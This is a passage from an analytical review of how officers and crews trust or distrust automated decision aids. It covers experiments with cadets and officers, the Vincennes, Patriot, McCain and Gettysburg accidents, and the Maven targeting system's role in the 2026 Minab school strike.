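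Switching measures reliance, though, not bias. It counts a participant who fixed a mistake by following correct AI advice the same as one who followed wrong advice. The curve therefore shows that the most knowledgeable people changed their answers less often, but not that they relied on AI the right amount.

The high-scoring end of the curve is also based on few people. Only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. The highest score was 0.86. Based on the published coefficients, the fitted switching rate seems to be about 19 per cent at that score and to reach 16 per cent only at a score of 1, which nobody achieved. The unadjusted switching rates also fall among high scorers, so the decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

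The rise in trust at the lower end matters more for military schools, because most officers who take a short course on AI will start with little knowledge of it. If a little knowledge makes people more trusting, a two-hour introduction could leave some officers worse at oversight than no course. But Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not teach them anything. People who read about AI in the news may simply like it more than people who don't.

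### West Point cadets against the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for a very small bonus on their course marks. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 respondents to the 2022 nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

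The researchers counted mistakes only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. They recorded automation bias when someone changed their first answer to match wrong advice from the AI, and algorithm aversion when someone did not follow correct advice.

| Measure | Trials included | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, actual share | All easier trials with AI advice (516 and 1,592) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
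| Followed wrong advice, predicted by a regression | Easier trials in which the AI's advice was wrong (870 in total) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, actual share | All easier trials with AI advice (516 and 1,592) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows describe the same behaviour with different denominators. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 per cent, and the public did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 per cent. But the AI was right in roughly half of those trials, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The regression leaves out the trials with correct advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and experience of it. Halving the denominators without those adjustments gives 7.8 and 18.0 per cent, close to the regression's figures.

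The second row shows how often bad recommendations misled people. Cadets were misled about one time in twelve, and the public more than one time in six. The uncertainty ranges, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to believe. If about half of the cadets' 516 trials came with correct advice, their 229 rejections would mean that they rejected good advice almost nine times in ten. Yet in practice they had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly by themselves. The count probably includes every trial in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch, even if the participant's first answer already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The two similar percentages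 are therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusions that cadets and civilians are equally averse to good advice and that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

Other results do suggest that the cadets were more discriminating than the public. They switched answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The public switched in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of cases respectively. The researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the description did not predict it, but paying attention to a system's test record would be sensible in a headquarters. The cadets were also more likely than the public to see benefits in AI, and less likely to think it more accurate than people.

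### Whether education explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, makes appropriate use more likely, but say they cannot definitively prove it. The gap between the two groups makes the case for education look stronger than it is.

West Point cadets choose a military career, and the academy selects them from many applicants, so they may have differed from other students before their first class. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the public sample used for comparison came from nine countries. Women made up 28 per cent of the cadets and 57 per cent of the public sample, and a larger share of the cadets studied science or engineering.

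The surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is true, but the experiment measured how people respond to AI advice, and using chatbots in the meantime could have made them more or less likely to follow it.

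Skill at the task is a more serious problem. In the practice rounds the public identified 52 per cent of aircraft correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice, so part of what counts as automation bias in the public may have been reasonable behaviour. The gap in automation bias remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, which counts in the cadets' favour. But five practice rounds are a crude test of skill, so the adjustment probably misses some of the difference.

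Cadets scored much higher than the public on the index of AI background, 0.41 against 0.25. Yet in the same regression, once group membership was controlled for, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted whether people followed wrong advice. This is the result that fits the education explanation worst. A defender of the theory could answer that the regression tested only for a linear effect and may have missed one that rises and then falls. Even so, nothing in the data ties the cadets' advantage to what they knew about AI. It could equally come from military training in general, from the academy's selection of applicants, or from cadets trying harder on a task that resembled their future job.

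The results also provide little evidence about officers on a targeting staff. The cadets had not yet served as officers, and the researchers call for similar tests on sergeants and mid-career officers. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something that the AI had failed to mention.

The experiment's AI was also wrong about half the time, which no armed force would tolerate in a system it had fielded. This probably made the task easier in one respect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A cadet who sees ten aircraft in a survey of about 12 minutes has much less time to grow complacent than an analyst whose software has been right for the last four hundred images.

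### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers closer to high command about hypothetical military uses of AI. They were students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, and most were majors, colonels or their naval equivalents.

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023) describes an experiment in which officers each read one of several scenarios, which varied whether the AI was used on the battlefield or for strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine oversaw it. Compared with a baseline group, officers' trust fell most, by 18.8 per cent, when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight. It fell by 10.5 per cent when a human oversaw strategic AI. Officers were more willing to support battlefield AI under machine oversight than to trust it, perhaps because they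 felt obliged to accept weapons they expected future wars to require.

More educated officers trusted AI less, but this is not direct evidence that education makes people more careful, because Lushenko did not assign officers to different levels of education. The officers were also a convenience sample, chosen because they were available and not to represent the whole force. Lower trust is also not the same as better judgment. None of the scenarios had a right answer, so an officer who distrusted an excellent system would have looked as careful as one who distrusted a poor one.

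The second experiment shows in more detail what officers consider. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), officers rated nine profiles of an AI technology that the US Army might use in a large war. Each profile combined features at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians it killed. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature raises or lowers trust.

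The greatest risk to civilians lowered trust by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the smallest risk. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with some human control. Maximum precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Trust depended little on whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had it. One officer wanted precision "above 95 percent" from a strike system that left no human to hold accountable.

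These priorities are sensible, and they are evidence against the idea that officers defer to machines without thinking. But Lushenko told the officers how precise each system was and how many civilians it would kill, whereas a commander in a real headquarters has to find that out or notice that nobody knows. The article is about strategic decision-making, but most features in its profiles would suit a drone or a ground vehicle better than software that advises a president on whether to escalate a crisis.

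Cadets seem to hold similar views. Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow examined the common assumption that young personnel will trust AI in war in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). According to Lushenko, both cadets and senior officers accept AI that supplements human judgment but do not want to hand decisions over entirely.

Surveys like these measure attitudes, which may not carry over into behaviour. In the West Point comparison, people who thought well of AI were no more likely than others to follow its wrong advice. An officer who tells a researcher that humans must have the final word might still approve whatever the AI recommends.

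### Deciding whether to shoot

Two recent experiments came closer to the decisions that matter. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to play the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting a patrol. In each of 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger approached and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. The rules allowed trainees to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a phone or camera in others. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software produces, and these labels were sometimes wrong.

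The labels, whether correct or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. The trainees did need help. In one set of clips, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so they often shot someone who posed no threat.

Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, and they suggest that this warning may have led some trainees to ignore the labels completely. If so, a warning can prevent automation bias by producing algorithm aversion, but any benefit the software might have offered is then lost. The experiment can't confirm this because it had no group without the warning. Alternatively, the trainees may have preferred their own judgment because they could see the stranger themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect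 of the labels. Almost half of the trainees had taken a course in military ethics, but the article does not compare their decisions with those of the others.

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the Journal of Conflict Resolution put online in July. It reports two experiments with a close copy of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

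The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky criticizes legal scholars for often assuming this bias without evidence, but notes that the experiment is a single study with clear limitations.

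This is the best evidence so far against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to targeting software, but it does not show that they oversee the software well. Approving the machine's targets less often is an improvement only if those targets are worse than the human officers', so the approval rate alone does not show which group judged more accurately. The abstract describes the effect of more detail as more thoughtful evaluation, but a persuasive explanation can also lead people to approve a bad target. As Kahn and colleagues note, research on automation bias suggests that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

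Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are watching and that nobody will die. In a real operation, fatigue, a queue of targets and a superior who wants results could push someone who would be cautious in a survey towards approval. Fear of killing civilians could have the opposite effect. Even so, the results from Israel, Australia and West Point make it unsafe to design a course on the assumption that every officer trusts machines too much. A course that teaches only suspicion would not help an officer who already ignores correct warnings.

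### Training as the treatment

None of these military experiments varied what participants had been taught. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had varied this years earlier, mostly with civilians in simulators.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. Participants could call up readings to check each diagnosis before acting on it. Some had seen the software give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others had only been told that it could. Those who had seen it fail were later less complacent and checked more of the relevant readings, but they still did not check everything they needed to.

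During the test, the software eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. The participants who acted on it tended to be those who had checked least, but most people who checked too little did not make this mistake. The experiment had too few participants to establish whether the training prevented the mistake. Its firm result is about checking, which is only a step towards catching errors.

The Australian trainees gave the software no weight, while Bahner and colleagues' participants who had only heard a warning relied on it too much, possibly because checking took them more effort. A trainee could see the stranger on the screen without doing anything extra, but checking a diagnosis meant calling up one reading after another. Much military work is more like checking a diagnosis. An analyst who doubts a target has to open the original images, find the date of the last report and perhaps telephone another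 unit, so a warning that software makes mistakes may change very little.

In an earlier experiment, *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared people who worked alone on a simulated flight task with people who worked in pairs, and trained some of them about automation bias. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error, which should concern any headquarters that relies on a second person to catch mistakes.

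In their review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. This is compatible with the two experiments, since training can make an error rarer without preventing it. But it means that a certificate does not prove an officer is no longer susceptible. The review's conclusion also makes the West Point result less reassuring, because the aircraft task tested only errors of commission, the kind that training had already reduced in Skitka and colleagues' experiment.

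The human-factors results suggest that practice with failures is better training than lectures about them. A Patriot crew's simulator drill, for instance, could introduce an unannounced fault after a long run of correct identifications. The drill should also include aircraft that the system misses altogether, since learning to doubt alerts does not teach a crew to look for aircraft when there is no alert. This advice rests largely on small laboratory studies of older automation that produced a diagnosis or an alarm. Officers may find it harder to resist a language model that answers their objections with fluent reasons.

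Military academies could test this fairly cheaply. A school that cannot teach a new AI module to every class at once could randomly choose which classes take it first. Both groups would then do a task with advice that is usually right, occasionally wrong and sometimes missing a necessary warning. Researchers would have to record first answers as well as final ones, so that they don't count agreement with good advice as rejection of it.

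## Accidents with automated weapons and ships

Unlike experiments, accident inquiries record what trained crews did when lives were at stake, sometimes second by second. Four American cases are especially useful because investigators examined both what the automated system displayed and what people did. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft. The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, and in 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet. These crews used conventional software, not AI that learns from examples, but like users of newer systems they had to decide how much to trust what the system displayed.

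### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airlines and Iran's air force used. About seven minutes after the ship first detected the plane, Captain Will Rogers III decided to fire, and all 290 people on the Airbus died.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) combines an inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty with comments from the senior officers who reviewed it. Data tapes from the ship show that its Aegis combat system, which connects the radar, displays and missiles, accurately tracked the airliner as it climbed. But the crew told the captain that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter diving towards them and gaining speed.

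The error seems to have started with a transponder reading. A sailor received a military code once, early in the flight, and identified the plane as an F-14. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had to move the device's search area by hand to keep it on the target. A petty officer then repeatedly reported that the plane was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced that an attack is coming misreads information that doesn't fit. The captain's main adviser on air defence, who said he "had no reason to doubt" the reports, passed them on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him.

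The Vincennes is a weaker example of algorithm aversion than it first appears. Writers often describe the crew as overruling a correct machine, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. On Crowe's account, there was no machine verdict to reject. The crew had accurate data but did not read it, and the officers' error was too much trust in their colleagues more than distrust of the computer.

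The accident is also hard to blame on a lack of teaching alone. The adviser had served on the ship for five years and was fully qualified. Rogers had moved him to a seat beside the captain, which left another air-defence post to an inexperienced officer who had qualified only through on-the-job training. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, concluded that this change removed a check on the reports. Crist thought the false report of a dive might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the plane was close enough to attack whether it was climbing or diving. If Crowe was right, a crew that read every number correctly might still have fired.

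The reviewers found no culpable conduct on the ship. They cited stress, lack of time and Iran's decision to let an airliner fly into a battle. The defense secretary ordered Crist to withdraw an administrative censure. Crowe judged that Aegis had performed as designed, but he asked for better displays, including one showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

The crew's mistake also passed up the chain of command. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Like many commanders who receive a machine's output second-hand, he had only the crew's account of what the screen showed.

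### Patriot missiles in Iraq

The Patriot crews of 2003 made nearly the opposite mistake by believing a system that was wrong. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding recounts the incidents in *Machine Failing* (2024). On 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy's and fired a missile at it. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

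Patriot's software could misclassify an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Several Patriot radars working close together could also produce "ghost tracks", false signs of a ballistic missile, and these contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. British investigators estimated that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide. In some of the incidents Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, so a human in the loop confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft.

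The crews' training and experience made this more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite criticism that Army air-defence training emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Patriot had also had a good reputation since the 1991 Gulf War, and crews became used to reacting quickly and trusting the system. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but according to Ding the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. Like the commander who had never heard of the harvest problem, the crews did not know about the fault.

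In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found a series of human and machine failures and criticised the system's displays, software and operating rules. It also recommended that operators have more control over firing.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot for decades and worked on the Army's response to the accidents. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) examines what this experience implies for automation in other weapons. The published summary attributes the accidents to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". The laboratory's follow-up project began as a study of whether operators were alert enough. After reviewing 20 years of Patriot's development, the researchers warned against blaming the operators too much. Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares traced the operators'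 shortcomings to earlier decisions by software engineers, testers, trainers and unit commanders, among others.

That list includes trainers, so Hawley's work supports better training, though not as a complete solution. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who argues more strongly for training, saying that a semi-automatic system becomes fully automatic in practice if its staff are inadequately trained.

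### The USS John S. McCain

The McCain accident, which involved no weapon, shows what can happen when people don't know which of them is in control. The crew steered the destroyer by touch screen and could move control of the steering and propellers between stations on the bridge. Early on 21 August 2017, near Singapore, a sailor transferring control of the propellers accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman believed the steering had failed. The ship turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died in the collision.

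ISHN's *Collision that killed ten sailors was due to insufficient training*, a trade magazine's account of the official findings, explains that the steering worked throughout, but from another station. Control could be transferred by mistake because the system was in a backup mode that lacked one of the normal safeguards. According to Ding, the captain had become used to this mode partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials. He responded by choosing a setting that felt more manual but was less safe.

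The U.S. Navy concluded that nobody on the bridge team, including the captain and the second-in-command, had been properly trained to use the console during a steering failure. Several of the sailors on watch had come from a ship with "significantly different" controls, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, and nobody had compensated for the difference, so their experience at sea was little help.

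The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a civilian agency, gave the clearest official finding on training in any of the four cases. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* gives the probable cause as the Navy's weak oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The board also found that the design of the touch screens made the crew's errors more likely. But the collision came up to three minutes after the sudden turn, and a sailor who had practised this failure would probably have checked which station had the steering and might have regained control in time.

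### The USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile hit it. A second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that US forces had attacked earlier that night.

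A year later, the Navy released a heavily redacted investigation, which Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes in detail. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which reads aircraft transponders, had repeatedly malfunctioned. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. People on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

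TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on duty did not know about the IFF failure. The absence of a friendly signal suggests an enemy only if the equipment that receives the signal works. The crew could not have learned from a course on automation which equipment was broken that night, so somebody had to tell them when they came on watch.

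The ship had also had little practice with the rest of its carrier strike group. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack. But Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. They failed to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake, although they had trained and certified in it. Even after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the watch went almost five minutes without giving an order to hold fire.

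Investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. Investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The official announcement, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to too little joint training, weak backup and poor cohesion, and does not mention the faulty equipment.

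| Case | What the system showed | What the crew believed | Gap in preparation | Main official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A climbing aircraft; one misleading military code | A diving fighter | Inexperienced officer in a checking role | Stress, lack of time and Iran's conduct |
| Patriot | Aircraft as missiles; false missile tracks | The display was right | Rote drills; no lesson on a known fault | A chain of human and machine failures |
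| McCain | Steering moved to another station | The steering had failed | No proper training for steering failures | Weak Navy oversight and insufficient training |
| Gettysburg | Friendly jets as "unknown" | Incoming enemy missiles | Little practice with the strike group | The captain's decision; poor backup and joint training |

### How the Army and Navy organised similar automation

Aegis and Patriot have similar capabilities. Both track aircraft and missiles, use set rules to identify them as friendly or hostile, pick out threats, and have manual and automatic firing modes. Kahn and colleagues therefore look to how each service organised its people to explain the difference between the Vincennes and Patriot accidents.

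The Army relied more on automation than the Navy, which gave its crews a larger role. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning and told crews to send other aircraft to look at the contact.

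Kahn and colleagues conclude that training and procedures can build a bias into an organisation, and that neither service's approach removes the risk of an accident. Their account is persuasive for Patriot, where a default setting, repetitive drills and past success all encouraged the same bias. It is less persuasive for the Vincennes. The 1991 manual appeared three years after the ship shot down the airliner, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from the accident more than what the crew had believed. The two services also had different jobs, and some of the contrast between them may arise because ballistic missiles were a greater threat to the Army.

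The Gettysburg accident, a month after the study came out, further complicates the contrast, because a crew from the service that supposedly taught people to doubt their equipment trusted equipment that had been failing for weeks. The 1991 manual may also have made this kind of mistake more likely. Its rule when time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives is that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The Gettysburg's crew may have worked under different instructions by 2024, but warning crews that transponders fail does little good if the rule is to treat an aircraft that doesn't reply as hostile.

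Adding people does not necessarily add checks either. Three other sailors on the Vincennes supported the petty officer's report of a dive, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that view independently, since they could all hear the same voice on the same circuit.

### Crews that made the right decision

On 2 July 1988, the day before the Vincennes fired, another American ship, USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 that seemed threatening. Crowe's review covers the encounter in one sentence. Because no disaster followed, nobody published a study of what the Halsey's displays showed, how its officers had trained or how close they came to firing.

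This gap limits what the four accidents can show about training. Investigators found some weakness in preparation each time, but similar weaknesses may be common on ships that never have an accident. If nine in ten crews had them, there would be about a two in three chance that four crews chosen at random all did. To show that poor training raises the risk, researchers would need to compare crews that had accidents with accident-free crews that used the same equipment.

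The accidents can't show how often human judgment fails either. Patriot's record comes closest to a rate, since three of its 12 engagements in the war were friendly-fire incidents. But that count leaves out the successes that matter most here, the cases in which a crew correctly left a friendly aircraft alone.

Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a missed warning look more obvious than it did at the time. Ding argues that military boards of inquiry, usually staffed by officers who operate equipment, also tend to avoid questions that might implicate the senior officials who bought it. Fogarty's report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

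Records of near misses and cancelled attacks would be better evidence than more accident reports. The Gettysburg may have provided a useful comparison on the same night, when its crew targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it. If the Navy knows why the crew held fire, the reason would be at least as valuable to instructors as the account of the jet they shot down.

### Whether the fault lay in the software

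In Ding's rival explanation, the decisive mistakes behind such accidents happen years earlier, when the Pentagon buys the software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will use it mostly don't see it until the final tests. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Crews can end up with confusing screens, faults that only realistic use would have revealed, and known faults that are too expensive to fix.

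In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in Patriot's software had built up over long, continuous operation. Specialists understood the software and had already written a correction, but they did not understand how soldiers used the system. They doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it, so they did not treat the correction as urgent.

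If this explanation is right for most accidents, teaching officers about automation would not remove the main cause. But the explanation fits some of the cases much better than others.

Ding's evidence on the Vincennes's display is strong. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with Aegis's forerunners, argued for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA built the display without it, so in combat the crew had to work out the trend themselves by comparing readings. After 290 people died, Crowe asked for a very similar indicator. There is also a theory that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have read correct figures for the wrong aircraft. Software that changed a track number without an alert would explain that mistake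 better than poor training would.

The crew could still have caught the error with this display. Crist believed that a quick look at the adviser's console would have revealed the climb. A single altitude reading can't show a trend, but a correct one near the end would have contradicted the report of a dive. The petty officer had estimated that the plane reached about 11,000 feet before it began to dive, and it was above 13,000 feet when the captain fired. A better design would have made the check easier, but someone would still have had to make it.

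Patriot is Ding's best case. Problems with its IFF had surfaced in training exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it remained "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed them. Ding argues that even experienced operators could have done little, because they had neither the time nor the information to overrule the system. That is probably true of the person at the console in the final minute, but a commander who knew about the fault could have acted hours before the Tornado appeared on the screen, for instance by tightening the rules for firing when friendly aircraft were due to return.

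The McCain evidence is more evenly divided. The Navy's human factors specialists had no say in the touch-screen system, and crews routinely disabled the screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident. When the Navy eventually asked crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. These facts support Ding, as does the poor technical documentation, which would have made the system hard to teach. But the ship's steering still worked, and a drill could have taught the crew how to regain control from the other station. The NTSB's emphasis on training therefore seems right, as long as the Navy doesn't use training as an excuse to keep a bad console.

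Ding wrote before the Gettysburg accident, and some of what followed supports the theory. According to TWZ, Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board" and that they had spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. But more than 30 American warships had fought in the same campaign, many presumably with the same faults, and only the Gettysburg is known to have shot down a friendly jet. Faulty software therefore can't be the whole explanation. The crew didn't know about the fault and hadn't practiced enough with the carrier's aircraft, which helps explain why the accident happened on this ship, though with one accident among more than 30 ships, it could also have been bad luck.

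Ding describes one success. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, an in-house team that develops its products through repeated user feedback. When the number of flights overwhelmed the program, the team made several fixes within 12 hours. This is good evidence that close contact with users helps engineers repair software quickly. It is much weaker evidence about preventing friendly fire, because the mission lasted only 17 days and the program scheduled aircraft rather than selecting targets.

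Ding's explanation also leaves a role for training. Rebuilding Patriot's software to stop it mistaking aircraft for missiles might have taken years, but the Army could have told its crews about the fault as soon as the testers found it.

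## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The mistake that led US forces to hit the school had been in a database for about ten years, whereas the Patriot and Gettysburg crews had minutes at most to recognise theirs.

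US forces were relying heavily on a decision-support system at the time, so many people quickly blamed AI. The evidence for that is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists, because the Pentagon has not released its investigation.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of that project. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system puts data from satellites, drones, radar and documents on a single map. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select one, compare the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or ship that could attack it, order the strike and watch the result. A language model summarises documents and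 looks for patterns in the detections. At the start of the war, this model was Anthropic's Claude.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Most of those 2,000 were probably not scrutinising targets. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. But taken literally, 3 per cent of 2,000 people's time equals the work of 60 full-time analysts, three times the size of the new cell.

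Maven had 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that the number has since grown to roughly 80,000, based on the growth rate Palantir claims. Any count of officers who have studied AI should be compared with that estimate.

The error at Minab was an outdated record of what a building was for. Critics often cite Maven's accuracy when discussing the strike, but the published figures have little to do with this error because they measure whether software can recognise an object in an image. Air Force Times reports old Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

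### A thousand targets in a day

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after a month.

Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds per target, which would be the time available to check each one only if a single person had reviewed them one after another on the day of the attack. But US planners had been compiling targets in Iran for decades. The Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and many people can do this at once. If 40 reviewers had each worked 20 hours before the war began, they would have had 48 minutes for each of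 1,000 targets.

The real figure could still have been much too low. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and that older targets may not have been vetted again. An analyst who studied a building in 2012, however carefully, couldn't have seen what happened to it in 2016. An average also doesn't show whether some targets got a whole afternoon of review while others got none.

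Dividing the available time by the number of targets gives a more accurate estimate for whoever approves the list, since that work is harder to share. A commander who reviewed 1,000 targets alone over three ten-hour days would have less than two minutes for each. No public source gives the time anyone spent on the Minab site, which an investigator would need to know.

### How the school stayed on the target list

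The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base inside one compound. By early 2016, a wall separated them and the school had its own entrance. A play area was visible by 2017, and images from 2018 show brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

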